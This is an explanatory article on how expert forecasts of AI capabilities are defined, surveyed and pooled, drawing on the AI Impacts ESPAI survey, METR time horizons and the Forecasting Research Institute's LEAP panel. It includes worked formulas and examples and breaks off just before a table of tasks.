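# Near-term AI capabilities expected to reach human performance within a decade, and how experts rank them by risk

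## What counts as a capability, and as human performance

Researchers who survey experts on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly ask when an AI system will be able to do a given thing as well as a person, and how much harm could follow if people misuse that ability or the system goes wrong. A list of the AI capabilities that deserve most worry over the next ten years requires both answers, which usually come from different surveys of different people. AI researchers and practised forecasters supply most of the dates, while specialists in policy and security supply many of the risk ratings, so the two sets of answers rarely concern the same capability in the same words.

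The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI, 2023), run by the research group AI Impacts, covered both timing and risk. It surveyed 2,778 researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Each estimated when AI would be able to do four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website, and 1,345 of them also rated their concern about 11 scenarios, such as deepfakes, the spread of false information and authoritarian control. But nobody rated how much harm would come from a machine that could do one of the 39 tasks.

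A *capability* is something an AI system can do to a stated standard, whether or not anyone has put it to use. A *milestone* is a capability worded precisely enough that people can later agree whether a system reached it, and when. For example, "AI can build a working payment site from a written specification, with no further help" is close to a milestone, while "AI can program" is too broad because it only names a field of work.

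*Feasibility* is the point at which somebody could build a capability, and *adoption* is the point at which people widely use it. Adoption can come much later. A bank, for example, might keep its human telephone staff for years after a machine could replace them. For the 2023 survey, first reported in full in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible once a lab with as much money and talent as any could get it working within a year of deciding to, whether or not any lab would choose to try. Feasibility is usually the better date for a list of dangers, because one determined user is enough to do harm. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task without one may be feasible too, because the labs may not have tried it.

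*Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Many survey questions don't separate the two, so a researcher who reports "extreme" concern about deepfakes could mean that a minor harm is almost certain or that a disaster is unlikely but possible.

### Wording a milestone

A forecast starts with a written milestone, and the hardest phrase to define is "as well as a human". The ESPAI tasks compare AI with people across nearly the whole range of human skill. For laundry, the standard is the median employee of a clothing shop. For everyday translation, it is someone fluent in both languages but with no skill as a translator, and for a text in a newly discovered language, it is a team of experts. For the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, it is the best human entrants. A system could surpass the typical person years before it surpassed the best in the world, and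 AI could be said to have reached "human level" at either point.

The amount of practice a machine is allowed also matters. Two ESPAI tasks involve the same family of Atari video games, and it is not obvious which is harder. In one, the machine must beat professional testers at every game but can train for as long as it likes. In the other, it must beat novices at only half the games, but after just 20 minutes of play.

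Most ESPAI tasks don't specify a success rate, so each respondent has to guess whether one success would be enough. The right rate depends on the consequences of failure. A shop couldn't use a payment system that worked half the time, but an attacker who can easily try a thousand networks, and who loses nothing by failing, might need only one success in fifty.

Definitions vary just as much on cost. Some require the machine to be cheaper than a person, some allow it to cost several times more, and some set no cost limit. Without a limit, a laboratory can meet a milestone with a demonstration that no business could afford to repeat. Such a demonstration still matters for risk if the likely misuser is a state, which may be able to afford it.

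The definition of a capability must also specify how much help the machine gets. In many ESPAI tasks, the machine gets a one-sentence description and no further human input. Others permit web access, or training on similar material. A person who breaks the job into steps and corrects mistakes along the way may be supplying much of the skill.

Finally, someone or something has to judge whether the milestone has been reached. The tidiest way is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks work best when a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for much valuable work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this limit in November 2026. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that call for judgement.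 According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these asked models to design new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The same models were still improving exponentially on some other measures. On that evidence, a forecast that "AI can do AI research" could be called right or wrong unless it specified who or what would judge.

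An event can also settle whether a machine has reached human performance, such as winning a tournament or getting a song into the charts. Several ESPAI tasks mention such events but don't require them. The machine must play poker "well enough to win the World Series of Poker", and its song must be good enough to reach the US Top 40. A win would settle the question, but a panel of good judges might too, and the wording doesn't specify one.

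The third way is a vote. The Forecasting Research Institute uses it in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests) that it surveys in waves. A vote can cover questions too broad for any test, but it also changes what is being forecast, because panellists are predicting one another's opinions.

The institute missed that difference in an early wave of the panel. It asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) rightly criticised this reading. If every panellist were certain that 23% of the panel would pick the scenario, they would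 give it almost no chance of winning the vote. The institute accepted the point, and a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, records the corrected wording, which gives the figure as an expected share of panellists.

### Three definitions, line by line

The table compares three real definitions on these choices. The ESPAI entry is the task of building a payment-processing website. The LEAP entry is the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI with the full range of human abilities. That definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey wave from April and May 2026. The last column is the *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes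 at a stated success rate.

| | Payment site (Grace and colleagues) | AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Time horizon (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI must do | Build a site from scratch that takes payments securely, from a set of specifications | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
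| Human standard | None | A professional at the 90th percentile, as of 2025 | Time that skilled professionals new to the project need |
| Success rate | None | None for a single task | 50% or 80% |
| Cost limit | None | Five times the cost of equivalent human labour | None in the definition |
| Help allowed | No human input after the specifications | Not stated | Tools and instructions generally like those of the human testers |
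| Who settles it | Nobody named | More than half of LEAP panellists | METR's test suite, mostly with automatic scoring |

The payment site is the easiest of the three to picture but the most loosely defined. The site only has to work, with no human standard to meet. That leaves open how well it must work and whether one good site out of twenty attempts would count. Two respondents with the same view of AI progress could give dates years apart because they answered those questions differently.

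LEAP's definition of AGI specifies the human standard much more precisely. Fixing the standard at 2025 performance keeps the target from rising as professionals start working with better AI. But because the definition says "every", a single occupation where AI falls short is enough to delay the date. A footnote to the same post summarizes the milestone as beating "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That is a different forecast, with a higher human standard than the 90th percentile, a vaguer share of tasks, and no cost limit.

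### What a time horizon measures

METR's definition is based on task length rather than any particular job. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For most tasks, it does this by paying people to do the task and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) six times on each task. Finally, it fits a curve for the agent's chance of success at each task length and finds the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

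The curve is logistic. If *t* is the human time and *p* the chance of success, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · log *t*

where the logarithms are natural, *a* reflects the agent's overall ability and *b* how quickly it falters as tasks grow longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is *e* raised to the power *a*/*b*. At 80% the odds of success are four to one, and the horizon is shorter by a factor of 4 to the power 1/*b*. With *b* equal to 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80%. Both figures describe the same agent on the same day, which is why a horizon without its success rate means little.

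Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean, as people often assume, that the agent works for two hours. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the agent does not have an even chance on each two-hour task. METR's example is GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon at the time of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. This leaves a gap for anyone interested in jobs where one failure in five is unacceptable.

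The human times used to calculate METR's time horizons are less precise than the reported figures suggest. METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who knew it would often be faster. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler calculated how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 up or down, but the growth rate changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate, including the estimate used to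 decide whether a model has reached a milestone such as "an eight-hour horizon".

Measured horizons also depend on the task suite. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, with no change in either model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

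Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and climbed fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

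METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much real work. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's scale with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Extrapolation may explain some of the gap, since the extrapolated horizons are not METR measurements of the models concerned. But it is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large, and the messiness of real work probably explains much of the rest.

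The time horizon is still a reasonable milestone. It is the only one of the three that specifies a success rate and a scorer, and the Forecasting Research Institute has based forecast questions directly on the 80% figure. A careful question would also specify the version of the suite.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Two ESPAI questions about the end point of automation provide the clearest evidence that wording matters. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists once machines, working without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. *Full automation of labour* (FAOL) exists when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work where being human is the point, such as serving on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

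In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but of full automation of labor (FAOL) only by 2116. Yet FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon after, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job.

Different researchers answered the two questions, 1,714 on tasks and 774 on occupations, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and random groups of that size should roughly agree. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers, which show the gap even before analysts turn them into dates. The median estimate for the chance of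 success within 20 years was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the reason, but they suggest several explanations. The simplest is a framing effect, in which people respond differently to the words "task" and "occupation" even when both describe the same event. A similar explanation is the order of the questions. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs.

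Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, which could also contribute to the gap but can hardly explain all of it. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the FAOL forecast reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI forecast is already above 50%. Even if a disruption ruled out automation completely, respondents would need to put the chance of one by mid-century at about 60% to explain that difference. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it would be strange for the typical respondent to believe this and not mention it.

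Grace and colleagues also suggest two possible misreadings, based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Or they may estimate when society will actually automate the last job, rather than when it will be feasible to do so. The second seems quite likely, since "full automation of labour" sounds like a description of an economy. The survey data give less support to the first. When respondents named the occupations they expected to be automated last, the largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77. These are not manual trades, though computer scientists may be inclined to think their own jobs the hardest. The journal version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, omits both misreadings but keeps the framing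 effect, the order of questions and the clause about disruption.

A less charitable explanation is that respondents had not thought it through. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether they expect AI that does everything better than people to sit unused for generations, and concludes that they are "choosing not to think about this too hard". This is probably partly right, since respondents had a median of 16 minutes for the whole survey. But carelessness alone would scatter the answers in both directions, and these lean the same way every time, so something in the wording must also be influencing them.

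Better drafting might not fix this. In *FAQ*, a later account of the survey's methods, Grace explains that the team had trial respondents think aloud as they answered, and deliberately kept different versions of some questions after finding that answers depended on which version was used. Adamczewski instead treats the two questions as two framings of one and pools the replies with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The aim is to prevent selective citation. Of seven academic works that cited either date, six gave only the earlier HLMI date and one gave both. Pooling does prevent this, but it produces a middle figure that neither group of respondents gave, and Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the change. It is safer to quote both dates, with the question wording that produced each.

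### From a vague claim to a milestone

Consider the claim that "AI will hack as well as people". It names no person, no target and no test. The nearest ESPAI task asks for a system that, after one sentence of instruction, can discover and repair a vulnerability in open-source software that more than 100,000 people use. That is a good start on the target and the help allowed. But it concerns repair more than attack, one trivial flaw would satisfy it, and there is no human in it to compare with. A version that people could settle might read:

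> Before 1 January 2031, an AI system breaks into at least as many of 20 test networks as the median of ten professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Each tester has about five years' experience. "Breaks in" means gaining administrator control while ordinary automatic defences are running. The networks are new to the AI system and the testers, who all get the same tools, the same one-sentence goal and two working days per network, with no other help. Running the AI system costs at most five times the median tester's fee. An independent body, named when the question opens, runs the trial and publishes the scores. If no trial takes place, the question is void.

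Every number in the milestone is open to argument. Replacing the median tester with the best of the ten would probably make the date later, and dropping the cost limit would make it earlier. Someone who defends a hospital might prefer a low, fixed success rate to any comparison with people. The trial would also be expensive, at 40 working days for each tester, which is roughly why METR has so few measured human times for its longest tasks. The milestone's last sentence is there because of this expense. Without it, a forecaster who expected the machines to win easily might still answer "no" because nobody would pay for the trial.

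## How experts are chosen and their answers turned into dates

The date predicted for a milestone depends heavily on who is asked, even when the milestone is precisely worded. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Among the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. It isn't obvious which group to trust. Anthropic's staff know the technology far better, but they also chose to work there, presumably in part because they expected the technology to matter, and many stand to gain if they are right.

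Specialists disagree with one another as well. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier labs. The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The 2023 ESPAI respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. However, the two groups answered at different times, and the ESPAI date had moved thirteen years closer between 2022 and 2023, so the make-up of the groups may explain only part of the difference.

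### Whom to ask

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Grace and colleagues report that this produced about 21,800 names. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied.

Anyone can check such a rule, and it left nobody at AI Impacts free to favour experts with congenial opinions. But publishing research is a different skill from forecasting, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts have often forecast badly. Only 7.6% of these researchers said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. The rule also leaves out engineers who build AI systems without publishing, as well as economists and security specialists who might know more about what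 happens once a system is in use.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, draws on a wider range of people: more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and policy specialists, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. AI policy experts can't be identified from a conference's author list, so someone has to judge whom to invite, and readers have to trust that judgement. The wider range lets the institute ask several professions the same question and see where they disagree.

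*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's first report on the panel, uses "superforecaster" for two groups of people. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, used to run. The others were highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Both contests were about geopolitics. The report cites evidence that these people stayed accurate over several years, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. However, skill at predicting elections and border disputes does not necessarily carry over to machine learning.

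The panel's other advantage is that the same people answer repeatedly. The institute launched it in June 2025 and had completed three waves by that November. If the panel's average date moves, it is mainly because members changed their minds. ESPAI draws a new sample each time, so a change between surveys could come from a change in who answered. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, the last figure taken from the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The sampling changed most in 2023, when the team went from inviting a random half of the authors at two conferences to inviting all the authors at six venues.

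Grace and colleagues checked whether this break explains why the dates moved so much closer that year, and it doesn't seem to. In 2023, HLMI dates differed by only about three months between people who had published at the two original conferences and people who hadn't. Their dates for the full automation of labour (FAOL) differed by about six years, which is small compared with the 48 years by which that forecast moved.

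Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That 80% is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks, because the group was small and chosen for prominence. Such interviews are more useful for learning the reasons behind researchers' views, which short surveys mostly have no room to ask about.

### The people who did not answer

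About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take the survey. Critics have argued that respondents were self-selected, with those who fear advanced AI more likely to reply. If so, the results would reflect the opinions of a worried minority rather than those of the whole field.

The response rate was not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and would imply about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Grace adds that a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which recruited AI researchers in a similar way, got 4%. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be badly biased if the people who replied differed from those who didn't.

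AI Impacts took some precautions against self-selection. Its invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It also offered participants $50, after a pilot in which people offered the money replied at a substantially higher rate than others. Payment helps because it attracts people who don't care about the subject. But the invitation named the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey would ask about risk.

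Few people quit partway through, as those who disliked the questions might also have done. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. A larger group of 492 people, 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction.

The team then compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using public information about their careers. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations and people in Asia were also less likely to reply than average. Most of these traits had no clear connection with the answers, but respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They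 made up about 39% of those who answered the question. On a rough calculation, correcting for their lower response rate would make the average date a little under a year earlier. Critics would expect the correction to make it later if worried people were exaggerating how close the technology is.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have thought little about a topic are unlikely to take a survey to raise the alarm about it, so this rules out the idea that activists produced the 5% median. It is less relevant to the dates, for which AI Impacts reports no such check.

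None of these tests can show what the non-respondents believe. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of them, or roughly 1,570 people, stayed away for reasons connected with their opinions. If that is right, and all of them would have given a later date than anyone who replied, the true median would lie at about the 55th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, and the headline date would hardly change. This assumes that the remaining 14,000 non-respondents resemble the respondents. The assumption seems reasonable, but the industry figure is a reason for some caution, since the survey has too few researchers from the frontier labs, and they may hold different views from their academic colleagues.

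### Two ways to ask for a date

The form of the question changes the dates much more than any bias AI Impacts has found in its sample. ESPAI asks about every milestone in one of two forms, each of which produces three pairs of a year and a probability. In the *fixed-probabilities* form, respondents say how many years it will take for the milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the *fixed-years* form, they give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure is 40 years, because of a mistake in an early survey that the team kept for consistency.)

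A consistent forecaster would give the same forecast in both forms, but the fixed-years form produced later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, respondents who were given years put the 50% point for HLMI 34 years away, while those given probabilities put it 17 years away. Adamczewski's table of raw answers shows the effect. The median respondent said 20 years when asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance, but the median respondent asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%.

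This pattern is evidence that the wording affects people's answers, not that one group knew more, because AI Impacts randomly assigned half the respondents to each form. Each person kept the same form throughout to avoid confusion. It is less clear why the wording has this effect. One plausible explanation is that people treat the numbers in a question as a hint about what a sensible answer looks like. For example, mentioning 50 years may make that seem a normal time to wait, and asking when the chance will reach 90% may suggest that it eventually will.

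*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, estimates that framing can move a date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The gap between dates for tasks and dates for occupations is larger still. The question about occupations is also easy to misread. The review itself describes full automation of labour (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. Framing can have an enormous effect on estimates of very small probabilities. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

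To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave most questions to only a random subset of respondents. Each of the 39 tasks therefore drew only about 250 estimates, so the date for any single task is less certain than it would be if all 2,778 respondents had answered.

About 200 people gave lower probabilities for later dates, which is inconsistent because a machine built within 10 years has also been built within 20. Some of their figures added up to 100%, which suggests that they were splitting the probability among the dates instead of giving the total probability by each date. The team discarded these answers. It kept answers of "never" and recorded them as 100 million years.

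### From three answers to a curve

Three points don't give the chance for any other year, and nobody can combine the two question forms without a common scale. AI Impacts therefore fits a smooth curve to each person's answers. It uses the gamma distribution, in which the chance that the milestone arrives within *t* years of the survey is

*F*(*t*) = [1 / (Γ(*k*) · *θ*ᵏ)] · ∫₀ᵗ *x*ᵏ⁻¹ · *e*^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x*

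Here *k* controls the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis, while Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total chance equal to 1. If the respondent's three answers are the pairs (*t*₁, *p*₁), (*t*₂, *p*₂) and (*t*₃, *p*₃), the software looks for the *k* and *θ* that make the squared errors as small as possible:

(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

A respondent who gave the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question would put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 fits these answers well, reaching the three levels after about 5, 20 and 53 years. It also gives a chance for every year in between.

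Other people's answers fit less well, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski found that when the gamma curve fits poorly, it tends to match two of the points and miss the third, which is always the one at 10% or 90%. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. This gap adds little to the squared error, since the two probabilities differ by only about 0.1, but it changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1.

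Adamczewski recommends a different measure of error, the log loss, which penalises false certainty much more heavily:

−Σ [*p*ⱼ · log *F*(*t*ⱼ) + (1 − *p*ⱼ) · log(1 − *F*(*t*ⱼ))]

The sum runs over the respondent's three answers. Adamczewski also tried "flexible" curves that pass through all three points exactly. By an informal estimate, the original method fits more than 15% of the answers extremely badly. The combined curve still looks almost the same whichever error measure or family of curves one uses, apparently because most of the individual fits were already acceptable. Adamczewski is confident that the flexible curves are an improvement but rates their effect on the numbers as minimal.

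### Pooling the curves

The survey now has a curve for each person and needs a single one for the group. AI Impacts averages the curves year by year. With *n* respondents, the pooled chance is

*F*_mean(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

and the headline date is the year in which it reaches 50%. This is the chance one would give after picking a respondent at random and believing them. Adamczewski instead takes the median of the individual chances in each year, so that half the respondents give a higher figure and half a lower one.

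A small example makes the difference visible. Suppose three people answer in 2023, and that their 50% dates are 2030, 2040 and 2100. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each have a gamma curve with *k* = 1. If *m* is the number of years until a person's 50% date, the curve is then

*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

with *m* equal to 7, 17 and 77. By 2040, when *t* is 17, the three give the milestone chances of 81%, 50% and 14%. The average is 48.5%, so the averaged curve has not quite reached the halfway mark, and gets there in 2041. The median of the three figures is 50%, so the median date is 2040. Because the curves never cross, the person in the middle stays in the middle, and the median curve is simply that person's own.

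| Pooling method | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three curves | 2041 | 2092 |
| Median respondent | 2040 | 2062 |
| Average, if the third person says "never" | 2046 | No date |
| Median, if the third person says "never" | 2040 | 2062 |

The two methods agree closely at 50% because the early and late respondents almost cancel out. In 2040 the early respondent still has 19% doubt and the late one gives a 14% chance, and the small difference between those figures delays the averaged date by a year. At 80% the two respondents don't cancel out. The early respondent is nearly certain by 2062, so the average can rise much further only as the late respondent's probability rises, which takes another thirty years.

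If the third person says "never", the averaged curve can't rise above two thirds, and it has no 80% date at all. The median doesn't move, because it depends only on which side of the middle a person falls. (Averaging the three dates themselves would give 2057, but it breaks down as soon as anyone says "never". In the real survey, the mean answer for when FAOL would have a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, and the median was 70.)

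The same pattern appears in Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data. On every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the average and later overtakes it, so it gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL, taken separately, stay very close to the published ones, but the 80% dates do not. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2110 for HLMI and in 2843 for FAOL. Adamczewski's own forecast, which combines the two questions and uses the median, reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either. Averaging the two curves could not produce this result, because the average always lies between them. It arises because the large minority who think full automation is centuries away or impossible do not pull down the median as they do the average.

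For a list of capabilities that may arrive within ten years, the early end of the curve matters most, and the raw answers there show how much the mean and median can differ. Respondents who were asked for the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) within ten years gave a mean of 6% and a median of zero. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the mean was 18% and the median was 10%. Reporting only the median for FAOL would imply that experts see no chance of it in the next decade, although a minority of them see a substantial one.

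Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is the better choice, and picked it mainly because it gives the same answer whether one pools probabilities or years. The average seems preferable when the purpose is to anticipate danger. If one expert in six expects a dangerous capability soon, and nobody knows which experts are right, the combined forecast should give that minority some weight. But the average also gives full weight to people who misread the question or answered carelessly.

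Statisticians often recommend a more sophisticated way to pool answers, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme opinions more weight. If one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average barely moves, to 5.05%, while the geometric method drops to 1%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method on the ESPAI data because a single answer of 0% or 100% makes the pooled result 0% or 100%, and many respondents gave such answers. Trimming the extremes would avoid this, but the result would then depend on where one trims.

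Whichever method is used, a pooled date does not show how much the respondents disagree. Adamczewski's combined forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. For 2103, they ranged from 25% to 100%. The narrow band around the pooled curve in AI Impacts' charts is a confidence interval for the average, not the spread of individual forecasts, and it is narrow because the sample is large. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

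### A share of votes reported as a probability

Everything so far assumes that respondents gave a probability. LEAP's panellists instead forecast the share of the panel that would vote for "rapid" progress, which they put at 23%. The first report presented that figure as the probability of rapid progress.

The institute gave panellists three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030, "slow", "moderate" and "rapid", and asked them to forecast what share of the votes each would get as the best match for reality. It asked indirectly partly because a vote will eventually settle the question, so it can reward people for accuracy.

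With this wording, two panellists with different forecasts can give the same answer. One might see a 40% chance that half the panel will vote "rapid" and a 60% chance that only 5% will. The share this person expects is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%, which is 23%. The other might see a 10% chance of a breakthrough so plain that 95% of the panel votes "rapid", and otherwise expect 15% to do so. That also comes to 23%, even though the first panellist thinks it four times as likely that at least half the panel will vote "rapid".

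The two numbers would match if the panel were sure to vote unanimously and correctly, and everyone reported an average over the possible outcomes. But even with such a panel, people might not report an average. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, the blogger Yarrow Bouchard compares the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely could reasonably answer 100%, because that is the most likely result of the vote.

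The correction took about two and a half weeks. Bouchard published the post on 14 November 2025, at first objecting to the choice of scenarios. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied on 17 November. Murphy agreed to restore the words "best matching", which the report had dropped when it gave the results, but defended presenting the results as probabilities. Bouchard added the argument about vote shares on 20 November. By Bouchard's account, a blogger who writes as titotal then persuaded the institute that presenting the results as probabilities was an error.

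By 2 December the institute had corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*. A few days later titotal published a full explanation. The confusion went beyond one sentence, since a footnote in the report had summarised the question in yet another way, as the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice. That would have been a sensible question, and the answer would have been a real probability, but only about how the panel would vote.

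Bouchard's original objection is harder to fix by rewriting a sentence. Even the "slow" scenario has AI completing about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and the question offers nothing slower. Respondents may take this scenario as the least progress a reasonable person could expect, and raise their other forecasts to match. Murphy answered that "best matching" covers a world with less progress than that, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Both points are fair, but neither rules out an effect on the answers. The survey could test for one using ESPAI's method, by giving a random half of the panel a version in which AI stagnates and comparing the two halves' forecasts.

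## Which capabilities experts expect within ten years

In October 2023, ESPAI respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Some of these forecasts are now out of date, but they are still the best place to start because few other surveys estimate dates for so many separate abilities.

Grace and colleagues chart the tasks in order of their 50% dates but state the year for only a few. Summaries of the survey give enough other years to estimate the rest. AI Impacts put three tasks within five years: building a payment site, imitating a particular singer and fine-tuning a language model (improving an existing model with further training). It put writing a bestselling novel at about 2030. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) gave about four years for imitating the singer and seven for the bestseller. Tasks charted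 before fine-tuning should therefore have 50% dates no later than 2028, and those between fine-tuning and the bestseller no later than about 2030.

The table sorts all 39 tasks this way. The periods are accurate to within about a year, and the grouping by kind of ability does not come from the survey.

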